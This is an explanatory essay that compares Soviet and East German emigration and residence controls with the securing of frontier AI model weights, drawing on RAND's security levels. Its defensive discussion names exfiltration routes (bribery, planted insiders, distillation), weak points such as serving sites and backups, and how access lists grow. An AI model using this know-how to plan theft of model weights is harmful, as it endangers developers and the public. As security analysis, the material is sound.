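# Eastern Bloc exit controls and the West Berlin loophole as a precedent for securing frontier AI model weights

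## Exit controls in the Eastern Bloc and security for model weights: the two systems

Exit controls are the rules and barriers a state uses to decide whether its own people may leave. The Soviet Union and its communist allies, together called the Eastern Bloc, combined permits, criminal penalties, police checks and fortified borders. The system had a gap in Germany, where people could cross from East Germany into West Berlin. East Germany, founded in 1949 in the former Soviet occupation zone, lost about one in six of its people before it closed that crossing with a wall in August 1961.

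Training a frontier AI model, meaning one at or beyond the best capability of its time, produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A weight-security regime is the set of technical measures, company rules and laws meant to stop unauthorised copying of that file. Like the East German police, the people who enforce it have to stop one kind of departure while letting a great deal of ordinary traffic through. The comparison is limited to mechanisms, since a company that guards its weights is not holding people against their will, as East Germany did.

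### From the first Soviet rules to the opening of the Wall

The Bolsheviks, who had once demanded the abolition of passports, introduced passport controls two months after the revolution of 1917. From 1919 anyone travelling abroad needed the approval of the NKVD, the interior commissariat, and from 1920 also that of the Cheka, the secret police. General rules issued in 1922 ended nearly all legal departure. Illegal departure took longer to stop because the state first had to raise a special corps of border guards, which had made the frontier very hard to cross by 1928. Under a decree of 1929, officials already abroad who refused to come home faced execution within twenty-four hours of capture.

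The Soviet Union began controlling movement inside the country in 1932, when it introduced the internal passport. No one could live legally in a controlled city without this identity document. It carried a stamp called the propiska, a residence permit tied to an address and usually to a job. Kessler (2023), reviewing Albert Baiburin's history *The Soviet Passport*, calls the result a "system of exclusion". It divided the country into three zones. Strategic towns and industrial areas had strict limits on who could settle. In other towns a passport was enough. In the countryside people did not automatically receive passports, and the authorities began to issue them there only in 1974. Secret regulations set out who could live in places such as Moscow and Leningrad, and people found ways around them, including fictitious marriages.

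Older histories explained the internal passport as a way to keep starving peasants out of the towns during the famine of 1932–33. Baiburin, drawing on archives that opened in the 1990s, argues that the main aim was to clear important towns of people the regime thought dangerous: those with criminal records, "class-alien elements", and representatives of the old order. In both accounts, the passport worked by keeping people out of certain places.

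The communist authorities in Germany had to build a border where none had existed. After 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France divided Germany into four occupation zones, and they divided Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, in the same way. At first Germans could move between the zones, and many moved west. According to Harrison in *Cold War Berlin*, over several months from May 1952 the Soviets and East Germans cleared a strip five kilometres deep along the line between East and West Germany, demolished the houses in it and sealed it with wire and mines. They also closed most of the line between West Berlin and the surrounding East German countryside, blocked some streets inside the city and cut the telephone connections.

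The sector border between East and West Berlin stayed open to ordinary traffic. Berlin was still under four-power control, and Moscow refused to let East Germany close the border in 1953. Anyone who could reach East Berlin could therefore cross to West Berlin and fly on to West Germany.

East Germany next tried the criminal law. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Paßgesetzes der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik*, an amendment to the passport law dated 11 December 1957, set a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine for leaving without permission, which the authorities called *Republikflucht* (flight from the Republic). The same penalty applied to travellers who had permission but strayed from the approved destination, route or dates. Major adds in *The Berlin Wall crisis* that the authorities drastically cut the number of legal trips at the same time, and that from the spring of 1958 most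 of those leaving went through Berlin.

On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the sector border with barbed wire, and soon afterwards with concrete. Arrivals in West Germany fell from 207,026 in 1961 to 21,365 in 1962, according to *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)*, in German History in Documents and Images. Still, Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Flight & Division* counts some 787,000 people who reached the West between the building of the Wall and its fall. About 570,000 of them pressed the authorities until they got permission to leave, although they had no legal right to it and suffered repression for asking. From May 1989 thousands of East Germans crossed from Hungary into Austria or occupied West German embassies in Budapest, Prague and Warsaw, and the Wall opened on 9 November.

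### How many people left

Histories put the number of people who left East Germany before the Wall at about 2.7 million or about 3.5 million. Most of the difference comes from when the count starts.

German History in Documents and Images gives the lower total for the period from the founding of West Germany in 1949 to August 1961. That total matches the number of applications for admission, which West German reception offices began recording on 1 September 1949. The yearly figures add up to 2.74 million and peak at about 331,000 in 1953, the year of a workers' uprising in East Germany.

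Hundreds of thousands of people had left before anyone kept that record. *Flucht und Zuwanderung aus der SBZ/DDR 1945/1949–1961* (Heidemeyer, 1994), a study of West German refugee policy, reprints estimates that the historian H. Reinhard Koch drew from the 1961 census. He estimated that roughly 732,000 residents of the Soviet zone moved to the western zones between the last months of the war and the end of 1948. Adding these to the applications gives a total of about 3.47 million, which still omits the first eight months of 1949. The higher figure was already in circulation before the Wall went up, when TIME's *East Germany* (1961) gave 3.4 million for the fifteen years since the division.

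Neither total is an exact count of people. Applying was voluntary, and in 1956 the West German refugee ministry guessed that 10 to 15 per cent of arrivals did not apply. A comparison with the residence registers suggests 27 per cent, though Heidemeyer has doubts about the method. Other errors inflate the totals. A person who left, went home and left again could appear twice. The applicants also included Germans expelled from territories further east who had settled temporarily in the Soviet zone; one survey put their share at a quarter in 1955. About half a million people had also gone back by 1961, according to the registers, which are incomplete.

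After allowing for expellees, returners and children born in the West, Heidemeyer calculates that just under 2.75 million people who had come since the end of the war were living in West Germany in 1961. This figure is close to the total number of applications only by coincidence, since it covers a longer period and a narrower group. The yearly applications are the most useful series for judging how well the border held, because they record departures as they happened, including those of people who later returned.

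### Control over access and control over exit

The propiska system controlled where people could live, while separate border controls restricted who could leave the country. An engineer with a valid internal passport and a Moscow propiska met all the requirements for living in Moscow but still could not emigrate.

Computer security has counterparts to both. An access list names the people and programs that may reach a file. Outbound network controls limit what can leave the system, whoever sends it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, recommends both. To control access, it proposes authorising fewer people to reach the weights and requiring even those people to use software that makes copying difficult. To control exit, it proposes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

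The exit limit works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an answer to a user's question takes up very little space. If the hardware lets out ten gigabytes a day, users can still receive a great deal of text, but a thief would need a hundred days to move one terabyte, which gives the guards time to notice.

An access list does not stop a dishonest person who is on it. An exit control works without knowing who is dishonest, but it has to inspect or slow down everything that passes, which burdens honest users. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about both controls. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered output limits extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate use, while others called them ineffective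 and harmful to the service.

The comparison is also limited because East Germany was trying to keep the same people who were trying to leave. Model weights leave only if someone takes them, and that person's motives may have nothing to do with conditions inside the company.

### What weights are and who might take them

Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. (The term usually also covers "biases", another kind of learned number.) The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into. It exists before training starts and takes up far less space. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but nobody could memorize terabytes of weights.

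Developers want to keep the weights secret because they contain the result of everything spent on developing the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models when it wrote. A rival would need computing power, training data and the methods to reproduce such a model without stealing it, whereas a thief with the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model processes.

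Governments also have a national security reason to protect weights if the model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. A developer that keeps such a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy. These concerns don't apply to weights that a developer has deliberately published. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes a spectrum of openness among developers, and RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

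Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems where their owner keeps them. RAND lists 38 ways of attempting or assisting it, including stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws, bribery, extortion and having an agent apply for a job. It also lists distillation, which is training a second model on the outputs of the first. Distillation copies ability without moving the weights file, so security measures that monitor the file may not detect it.

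Other secrets are harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study of the know-how behind AI models, notes that this knowledge exists in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A company can keep its weights in a few places and guard them, so border-style controls should have their best chance of working there.

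### The five security levels

RAND's study sorts possible thieves into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 must also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2. An insider here means someone with authorised access to the protected thing or to the systems that guard it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Typical measures |
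|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, login with more than one proof of identity, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort; insiders are outside its scope | Weights only on servers, encryption, tracking of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders such as disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
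| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Output limits in hardware, encryption of weights while in use, integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a comparison with East Germany, whose exit controls were aimed at people already inside the country. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3, it classes them with outside criminal groups because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

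The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more cautious than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while an SL5 system is one "that could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The scale dates from 2024 and is based more on expert judgement than on trials. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore more useful for ranking attackers than for guaranteeing that a given list of measures will stop them, but they are still commonly used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name and its definition of the top level from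 RAND and aims to turn that definition into requirements for data centres.

### When a failure recurs

A failure in one system can predict a failure in another if both share its cause, but a resemblance alone is no basis for a forecast. The test is to take a particular failure of the exit controls, establish from the historians' evidence what caused it, and look for the same cause in a weight-security regime. If the cause is present, the failure recurs, though in a changed form if only part of the cause is present. If the cause is absent, the failure does not recur.

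"Cause" here means a condition whose removal would have ended the failure or greatly reduced it. There is unusually good evidence that the open crossing in Berlin was a cause in this sense. Arrivals in the West fell by about nine-tenths between 1961 and 1962, after the sector border closed, and it is hard to believe that the wish to leave fell that much in a few months. The open crossing explains why so many East Germans were able to leave, though not why they wanted to.

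East Germany's labour shortage is a failure that does not carry over to model weights. The country ran short of workers because the doctors and engineers who left no longer worked there, whereas someone who copies weights leaves the original running on the developer's servers. The developer does lose exclusive possession of the model, but that is a different loss, and its causes need to be examined separately.

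A negative result therefore removes only one reason to expect a leak, and weights may still get out for reasons that had no counterpart in East Germany. A positive result can show that the way a company holds its weights has the same weakness that once defeated a determined state with a large police force. It cannot show how likely a leak is, because a probability cannot be estimated from the history of one border.

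## Residence permits with exceptions, and lists of who may reach the weights

The propiska was the Soviet Union's access list for its cities. The police enforced it for almost sixty years, and Moscow still outgrew the limits its planners set. Some people got in by fraud, but in the later decades most of the growth came from workers whom the authorities admitted temporarily and then allowed to stay.

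### Who could live in a restricted city

The police began issuing internal passports in the winter of 1932–33, starting with Moscow, Leningrad and Kharkov. *Migrants and Muscovites* (Elliott 2019), a history of labour migration to Moscow, lists the people they refused and expelled from the cities: criminals, "fortune seekers" and runaway kulaks (peasants whom the regime classed as rich and hostile). Others expected a refusal and fled first, for fear of the labour camps. Within a year the police had issued more than 27 million passports and extended the restrictions to the capitals of all the Soviet republics and to other important cities. They also issued passports in a belt 50 to 100 kilometres wide around the restricted cities, so that expelled people could not settle just outside.

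To live in a restricted city, a person needed a propiska as well as a passport. Applicants for a propiska had to show proof of a job in the city, and the police could look into their past. But a person could not find a job there without a passport and a propiska, according to a review of Baiburin's book in H-Soz-Kult. Together, the two rules would have shut out every newcomer, but an employer with permission to hire from outside could get around them. This gave employers a good deal of influence over who got in.

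Human Rights Watch's *Russian Residence and Travel Restrictions* (1992) summarises the later rules, set out in a decree of August 1974. Anyone staying longer than a month and a half needed a permit, and shorter-term visitors had to register within three days. Anyone the police refused a permit had seven days to leave. Fines started at ten roubles and rose to fifty for repeat offenders. The new home also needed enough floor space, at least five square metres per person by Elliott's account, but husbands, wives and minor children could join a permit holder however cramped the flat was. Local councils could refuse a permit in circumstances the decree did not foresee. The authorities followed secret instructions that kept changing, and they gave no reasons and heard no appeals.

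People wanted the permit for more than the right to an address, because without one it was hard to enrol in a school, see a doctor or even collect a parcel from the post office. The state also sent more consumer goods and building materials to restricted cities than to other places, so restricting a city gave people more reason to move there. Anyone leaving home for more than six weeks had to cancel their permit, so many Muscovites chose not to leave.

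Planners also tried to reduce the number of jobs that drew people to big cities. Batson (2017), in *How the Soviet Union tried to control the growth of large cities*, quotes a passage from Judith Pallot and Denis Shaw's 1981 book on Soviet planning. From 1931 the government wanted all new industry to go outside Moscow and Leningrad, and by 1956 it had forbidden new factories, and extensions to old ones, in 48 cities. The ministries that ran industry often built in big cities anyway. The Soviet demographer Viktor Perevedentsev, whose articles Elliott cites, thought they did so because workers there produced more and factories cost less to run.

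### The quota for outside workers

Moscow's General Plan of 1971 set a population limit of 7.5 million for 1985. The Five-Year Plan that began the same year called for more housing and consumer goods, and both required more workers in Moscow. Muscovites avoided heavy work on building sites and assembly lines, and workers had been free to leave jobs they disliked since the 1950s, so the city could not meet both plans with the people it had.

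The authorities dealt with the conflict by granting exceptions. Gosplan, the state planning committee, set production targets and the number of workers needed to meet them, and the ministries divided these among their enterprises. Each enterprise worked out how many workers it lacked, and Moscow's labour office then looked for pensioners, students and mothers at home to fill the gap. For any jobs still unfilled, the enterprise negotiated with the State Committee for the Use of Labour Resources for a "limit", or permission to hire a certain number of people from outside Moscow. Muscovites called these people *limitchiki*.

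A limitchik received a job, a bed in a dormitory and a temporary propiska. Officially the committee recruited workers in the provinces and sent them to Moscow, but about three-quarters of the limitchiki made their own way there and found work at the factory gate. The quota therefore mostly gave legal standing to people who had already decided to come. Of some 2,500 who left the Vladimir region in 1972, only 100 used the official channel.

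The cap on outside workers does not seem to have held their numbers down either. In the early 1970s Moscow's enterprises usually managed to hire only 85 to 90 per cent of the outsiders in their proposed limits. By then limitchiki made up nearly 40 per cent of the workforce in construction and car production, and the city was still short of labour.

A limitchik who quit or was fired lost the temporary permit at once, had to move out of the dormitory and had seven days to leave Moscow. Figures from one district, Lyublino, suggest that this sanction often worked. Of the limitchiki who arrived there between 1971 and 1975, 44 per cent left their jobs, and three-quarters of those also left the city, so about two-thirds of the arrivals stayed in Moscow.

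Those who kept their jobs could expect a permanent permit within several years. The city council set no minimum or maximum period, but it recommended three years for office workers and two for people who had first come to study at a Moscow trade school. The metro made its workers wait ten years. One of them reached the top of the housing queue after eight years but could not move into his flat because he did not yet have a permanent permit.

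Former limitchiki brought others to Moscow. Mikhail Kalinovsky, whom Elliott interviewed, came to stay with an aunt and uncle after his military service and found a job. He received a permanent permit and a flat when his son was born, and he helped all three of his brothers move to the city. Another man, Bartanov, came from Armenia in 1976 to work at the ZIL car plant. After two years he enrolled at Moscow State University, then changed employers and received a second temporary permit. He lost that permit when he left the job to become a sports trainer. He then petitioned the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, and got a third permit to live with a relative, although he no longer did the work for which Moscow had first admitted him.

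An enterprise had good reason to ask for a larger limit. It had to house its limitchiki, but it needed them to meet its plan, and the city had to deal with the crowding on the metro and the longer housing queues. The body that granted the exceptions had no strong reason to refuse, since its task was to supply labour, not to hold down Moscow's population.

### Marriage, favours and life without a permit

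People entered fictitious marriages because spouses were exempt from the rule on floor space, which very few strangers could satisfy in a housing shortage. An official might suspect that a marriage was false, but the document was genuine.

People could also get round the rules through favours. A Russian sociologist told Buckley how professors obtained permits for nannies from the countryside (*The Myth of Managed Migration*, 1995). A professor needed only one police officer's child in the class, who, Buckley adds, presumably passed the course. The nanny would typically marry a city man and leave, and the professor would find another, since a residence permit was enough to attract one.

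Other people lived without a permit. Many who could not get into a closed city settled in its suburbs and commuted, and some found illegal housing inside. With a boss's support they might eventually become legal residents, though Human Rights Watch reports that this sometimes took as long as fifteen years. Until then they had no right to hospital care or schooling. People with something to hide moved often or claimed to have lost their passports, which Kessler describes as a way to erase compromising entries. The secrecy of the rules probably helped all of them. If only the police know who qualifies for a permit, a neighbour or an employer cannot easily tell a lawful exception from a bought one.

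### Did the restrictions slow the cities down?

Moscow had 6.9 million people when its plan was drafted in 1970. The plan set a ceiling of 7.5 million for 1985, though Pallot and Shaw give it as 7 million. The city had passed both figures by 1978, when it had 7.8 million people. Leningrad's 1966 plan allowed for 3.4 to 3.5 million people by the late 1980s, or 4 million with the suburbs, but the city had already reached that level by 1970.

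Moscow missed its target, but it might have grown faster without the restrictions, so a comparison with unrestricted cities is a better test of their effect. Gang and Stuart's *Mobility where mobility is illegal* (1999) compared 308 Soviet cities and found that uncontrolled cities grew significantly faster than controlled ones of similar size in almost all cases. Their second paper that year, *The Political Economy of Russian City Growth*, examined 168 Russian cities in the 1980s and found that direct controls still helped explain growth after accounting for what made each city attractive.

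Mikhailova (2012), in *Gulag, WWII and the Long-run Patterns of Soviet City Growth*, describes the first of these papers quite differently. She writes that Gang and Stuart found "little or no effect" and that her own work confirms this finding. Her description is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which reports "pervasive differences" between controlled and uncontrolled cities. Her claim to confirm the finding depends on a check she describes in a footnote.

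Mikhailova mainly studied how labour camps, wartime damage and the evacuation of factories affected the growth of cities. She compared each affected city with similar unaffected ones, and also tried matching cities on restrictions, using Gang and Stuart's data. Few cities in her sample had restrictions, so the matches were poor. Her results for the camps and the war hardly changed in these estimates, which she did not publish, and she took this as indirect confirmation that the restrictions had not mattered.

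But the check shows only that ignoring the restrictions does not distort her estimates for camps and war. It does not measure the effect of the restrictions themselves. Similarly, a drug trial can give the same result whether or not the researchers match patients on smoking, even though smoking is harmful. Gang and Stuart's direct comparison is better evidence of what the restrictions did, and it suggests they had a real effect.

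The size of the effect is less clear. Many restricted cities also had a ban on new industry, so some of their slower growth may be due to missing factories rather than the permits. When people gave up on Moscow and settled in an open town, they also added to that town's growth, which makes the controls look more effective in the comparison. The towns around Moscow did grow faster than the city itself. On the other hand, the state tended to restrict the cities that people most wanted to live in. Without controls, these might have grown faster than the rest, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

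Historians who look at the whole urban system also disagree. In Pallot and Shaw's figures, the 24 largest cities of 1959 fell from over 25 per cent of the urban population to under 23 per cent by 1976. Elliott cites other historians who point out that cities of more than a million people held a growing share in the 1970s and 1980s. Both can be true, because Pallot and Shaw followed a fixed list of cities, while more cities joined the million-plus group as they grew. Buckley called the propiska a "paper tiger" and thought its measured effects might be only statistical error.

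Part of the disagreement is about what the propiska was for. *What Does It Mean to Control Migration?* (2012) argues that Soviet policy aimed to bring all internal migration under official supervision, never to suppress it. By that standard, a limitchik with a stamped permit was a success. Elliott takes a similar view and describes the temporary permit as an incentive that drew migrants into the jobs the state most needed to fill. The propiska worked fairly well for registering people and slowing growth, but it failed to cap numbers. An access list can fail in the same way if everyone on it has proper approval but the list is far too long.

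### How access lists grow

A developer that follows RAND's advice to authorise fewer people has to decide who needs access. In a table of controls, RAND suggests basing permissions on a person's role and keeping a central inventory of the models in use.

A company can draw up a short list on these lines, but people will ask to join it, usually for good reasons. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its internal values. A team that adapts the model to a new product must produce a modified copy of the weights. The engineers who run the service must load the weights onto many machines, and one of them must be able to get in and fix whatever breaks at night.

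Each team gets the full benefit of its own access, while the company bears the added risk of theft. A team with a launch date is in much the same position as a Moscow car factory with a production plan. If the manager who approves the team's requests is also responsible for the launch, they will be about as lenient as the labour committee was with the factories.

Temporary access can become permanent without anyone deciding it should. An engineer might get access for a month to repair a fault. The fault may come back, so nobody removes the permission. Colleagues then build a tool that runs under the engineer's account, and cancelling the account would now break the tool. The engineer also has reason to keep the access, since getting it back would mean another round of approvals. Muscovites who would not leave town for more than six weeks reasoned the same way.

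### How far the cause carries over

Knowing what caused the failure in Moscow helps in judging whether it would recur. The labour shortage is the obvious candidate, and the end of the Soviet Union provides a rough test. In the 1990s, when Moscow had widespread unemployment, the courts abolished the propiska and a registration system replaced it. The new system was more liberal on paper, but Elliott finds that it was much harsher in practice. Officials no longer needed to fill vacancies, and they often refused to register newcomers.

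People kept moving to Moscow even after officials lost their reason to grant exceptions and granted fewer. Construction and transport firms still had jobs that Muscovites would not take, and many hired migrants illegally, without registering them. By 2002 the city had more than 10 million people, about 3 million more than in 1970. The underlying cause was the demand for labour inside the restricted city, which the exceptions had allowed employers to meet legally.

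AI developers face the same kind of pressure to add names whenever work on the weights needs more people than the list allows. If they refuse, teams may borrow a colleague's account or keep a copy of the weights somewhere convenient. This is worse for security than a long list because nobody has a record of that access.

A bricklayer had to be in Moscow to build a flat there, so an exception for him had to grant the residence that the city was rationing. A researcher, by contrast, can often do the job without being able to copy the weights. The file can stay on a guarded server while the researcher sends it instructions through software that returns only results. The company can then let many people use the weights while only a few can read the file.

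Access through an interface suits some jobs better than others. Someone testing how a model answers questions never needs to see the file, but someone looking for a fault in how the weights load onto a chip may well need to. Researchers also tend to want things an interface's designers did not foresee, which gives them new reasons to ask for direct access. The number of people who can read the file will probably still grow, but from a lower starting point and more slowly than if every user had to be on the same list.

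Software can also end a permission automatically on a set date. Soviet permits had end dates too. After the war, a worker leaving a collective farm received a passport valid for one year, which could be renewed in the city if the job was extended for a second year. Few people went home when their passports expired, because renewal depended on the employer, who wanted to keep them. An expiry date on access to weights will likewise remove few people's access if the team using it can easily renew it. It helps when someone outside the team has to approve the renewal and the permission lapses if that person does nothing.

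Logging is a clearer gain. The Soviet police had to knock on the door to learn who was living in a flat, and a man could get rid of part of his record by losing his passport. A server can record every time an account opens the weights, in logs kept where employees cannot alter them. Logs also show who has not used a permission for months, so the list can be shortened without an argument, since a team can hardly claim to depend on access it never uses. But logs do not prevent misuse by someone whose access is valid.

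A propiska admitted one named person to one address, but an access list for model weights includes programs as well as people. If a program may read the weights, anyone who can change that program may be able to read them too, without being on the list. The same RAND table that calls for restricting access also calls for regular backups of the weights, and each backup is another copy with its own set of people who can reach it. A company that counts only the names on its main list could believe that twenty people can reach the weights when the true number is several times higher.

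## West Berlin from 1952 to 1960: how a partial closure redirects a leak

East Germany closed its long border with West Germany in 1952 but left the short one inside Berlin open. In December 1957 it also made leaving by taking a permitted trip and not coming back much harder. Fewer people then left, and a larger share of them went through Berlin. The yearly figures give a rough measure of displacement, the shift of a flow from a closed route to one that is still open.

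### Why the sector border stayed open

The four occupying powers had agreed in 1944 and 1945 to run Berlin jointly, as an area separate from their zones. The Soviet commandant left the joint governing body in 1948, and the city soon had two administrations, but nobody repealed the agreements. The International Commission of Jurists' *The Berlin Wall* (1962), a legal report on the closure, explains that people therefore kept the right to move between the sectors. East Germany made East Berlin its capital and applied its main laws there but never formally incorporated the city.

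Any East German could visit West Berlin briefly without a permit, but a long stay or a change of residence required permission. Crossing the sector border was therefore legal unless the person intended not to return. The border police could make only spot checks, and they had to guess at that intention from heavy luggage, nervous behaviour or an informer's tip. The commission thought a determined person could get past them relatively easily.

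The open stretch was about 43 kilometres long, or 3 per cent of the length of the inner German border, but it ran through the middle of a city. Major notes that hundreds of side streets crossed it, and the underground railway beneath it belonged to West Berlin. Some 52,000 East Berliners had jobs in the western sectors, and more than 1,500 of their children went to school there. About a thousand musicians, actors and stagehands travelled the other way to work in East Berlin's theatres.

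East Berlin was also East Germany's transport hub, so people who weren't planning to leave the country had to pass through it. Officials considered sending long-distance trains around the city and holding local trains for lengthy checks, but rejected both ideas.

East Germany was losing people across a border it could not close without Moscow's consent. Moscow refused in 1953, and it had its agreements with the three Western powers to consider. West Germany had no duty to help. *Republikflucht* (van Melis and Bispinck, 2006), a study of the East German files, reports that West Germany treated the newcomers as citizens, with the same rights and social benefits as its own residents, even if they were not recognized as political refugees.

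The Soviets and East Germans could do as they liked on their own side of the inner German border. They ploughed a strip about ten metres wide along the whole border, and guards fired without warning at anyone who set foot on it.

Away from the border, the police had few useful measures. For a time they confiscated the identity cards of people they suspected of planning to leave. In February 1954, a senior police officer told the Soviet authorities that the police had stopped doing this because most of the suspects had left anyway, without their cards.

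### From an East German town to a flight west

A mechanic leaving Dresden for the West in the mid-1950s would have taken a train to East Berlin with no more luggage than a weekend visitor, then ridden the city railway a few stops into a western sector. The risky part was the train to Berlin, where police might ask why he was going. By 1960 police were checking more closely, so people from Saxony and Thuringia took a few days' holiday in Mecklenburg, in the north, and bought their tickets home from there. Passing through Berlin didn't look suspicious because it was on the way home.

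Once in West Berlin, he would have registered at the Marienfelde reception camp, which opened in 1953. *Unsettled Germans* (Limbach, 2011) describes a health check followed by interviews with federal officials, representatives of the West German states that might take the newcomers, and the intelligence services of all three Western allies. Registration was nominally voluntary, but refugees could not get a residence or work permit without it. The average stay in the reception camps rarely fell below three weeks.

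The mechanic still had to reach West Germany from West Berlin, which lay about 160 kilometres inside East German territory. Railways, waterways, three motorways and three air corridors connected the two (Harrison 1993, *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'*). East Germany watched the land routes closely, so refugees flew. The West German government paid for their seats from Tempelhof airport (THF Berlin, *Vanishing point of Tempelhof*). Most then spent months in another camp, waiting for builders to finish housing near a job.

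The route therefore depended on the air corridors as well as the sector border. In 1953 officials in West Berlin examined more than 260,000 applicants, in a city of just over two million that was already short of work and housing. Without the flights, West Berlin would soon have had nowhere to put new arrivals. Many refugees stayed despite the flights, and their share of the city's population rose from 3.7 per cent in 1950 to 17.3 per cent in 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone/GDR in the Federal States*.

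### What the passport law stopped and what it moved

In the mid-1950s, East Germans with a permit to visit West Germany could also leave for good without going through Berlin. The government began to allow private visits again after the uprising of June 1953. It approved 7,840 trips in the first half of that year and 1,081,387 in the second. A growing number of travellers did not come back.

In 1953, West German reception camps examined three-quarters of their applicants in West Berlin. In 1954, when legal travel was open for the whole year, the share fell to 43 per cent. Some of the flow apparently moved away from Berlin once another route opened.

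The passport law of December 1957 was meant to close that other route. It extended the 1954 law against unauthorised travel abroad to cover travel to West Germany. A second law of the same day set penalties of up to fifteen years in prison for anyone who, acting for a spy agency or a business, persuaded someone to leave. The authorities also stopped giving permits to students, teachers and state employees, with rare exceptions. Private travel to West Germany fell by 75 per cent in 1958. Between January and October of that year, one of East Berlin's eight district courts received 110 prosecutions under the passport law.

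Applications for admission in the West fell from 261,622 in 1957 to 204,092 in 1958, according to West German ministry figures in *Viele wollten weg*, a set of teaching slides from Germany's civic education agency (bpb). East Germany's statisticians counted about 216,000 departures in 1958, roughly matching the Western figure. Over the same period, the share of people leaving through Berlin rose from about 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

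Multiplying the totals by these shares gives an estimate for each route:

| | 1957 | 1958 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All departures | 261,600 | 204,100 | −57,500 |
| Through Berlin (60%, then 90%) | 157,000 | 183,700 | +26,700 |
| By other routes | 104,600 | 20,400 | −84,200 |

On these figures, departures by the other routes fell by about 84,000. About 27,000 of those people, just under a third, left through Berlin instead, and the remaining 57,000 or so did not leave that year.

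A third is probably too high, because the share reached 90 per cent only towards the end of 1958. In Major's data, the shift to Berlin begins in the spring, so the year's average must have been lower. If it was below 77 per cent, the number leaving through Berlin did not rise.

The camp records suggest that departures through West Berlin rose. West Berlin examined 90,514 applicants in 1957 and 100,483 in 1958, while the number examined at the two camps in West Germany, Giessen and Uelzen, fell by about 60,000. The rise in West Berlin was about a sixth of that fall, so by this measure about one person in six switched to the Berlin route. The camp records are an imperfect measure of routes, since someone who crossed in Berlin could pay for a flight and apply in Giessen. But both methods suggest that the restrictions prevented more departures than they diverted, at least in the first year.

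The law may not have caused all of the fall. Van Melis and Bispinck think it was the main reason, but they also note that industrial output was growing and that rationing of meat, fat and sugar ended in 1958. If better living conditions persuaded some people to stay, they would have reduced the flow through Berlin too. In that case, more people must have switched to Berlin than the net increase shows, because the increase is what remained after subtracting those who would have left through Berlin but stayed.

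The restrictions also did little to hold some of the people East Germany most wanted to keep. Departures of doctors and scientists doubled between 1957 and 1958, and departures of teachers rose by about a third. New political demands on universities and schools gave them a reason to go, and employers in the West would compensate them for what they left behind. People with that much to gain were the least likely to be deterred by having to travel through Berlin.

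Total departures fell again in 1959, to 143,917, and then rose to 199,188 in 1960. If nine in ten people still went through Berlin, about 179,000 left that way in 1960, more than in 1957. Total departures were still 24 per cent lower than in 1957, so closing the other routes had a lasting effect. But the Berlin route could take everyone who wanted to use it, so the number of departures now depended mainly on how many people wanted to leave.

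### One weak point that nobody could close alone

The exit controls failed because a crossing stayed open in an otherwise closed border. Authority over that crossing was divided, which explains why it stayed open for nine years after the state had closed the rest.

The effects of divided authority and the open crossing are hard to measure separately, because East Germany closed the crossing in 1961 only after Moscow had agreed, which removed both causes at once. The inner German border helps a little, because Moscow and East Berlin needed nobody else's agreement to act on their own side of it, and they closed it within months of deciding to. Divided authority therefore seems to have done harm by keeping the Berlin crossing open. If the two governments had been free to act in Berlin in 1952, they would probably have closed the sector border too.

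### Where a model's weights are

The weights of a frontier model are usually in several places at once. During training, the cluster of linked machines saves a copy every so often, so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. The finished weights go to the data centres that answer users' requests, and each centre loads them onto many machines. If the developer also sells the model through other companies' clouds, as Anthropic does through Amazon's and Google's, those clouds need the weights too. There will also be backups. Software from outside suppliers helps to install, monitor and repair these systems, and a flaw in one widely used program may let an attacker into several of them.

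These copies are equally useful to a thief, who will look for the least protected one. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls for each stage of a model's life, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit and keeping them on secure servers, not on local devices. These measures work well for a backup, which can stay encrypted for years. They do less for a serving site, where the chips have to compute with decrypted weights. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory can reduce this exposure, but the site must still accept outside requests all day. RAND describes deployed models as "prime targets" because of their connections to other systems and networks.

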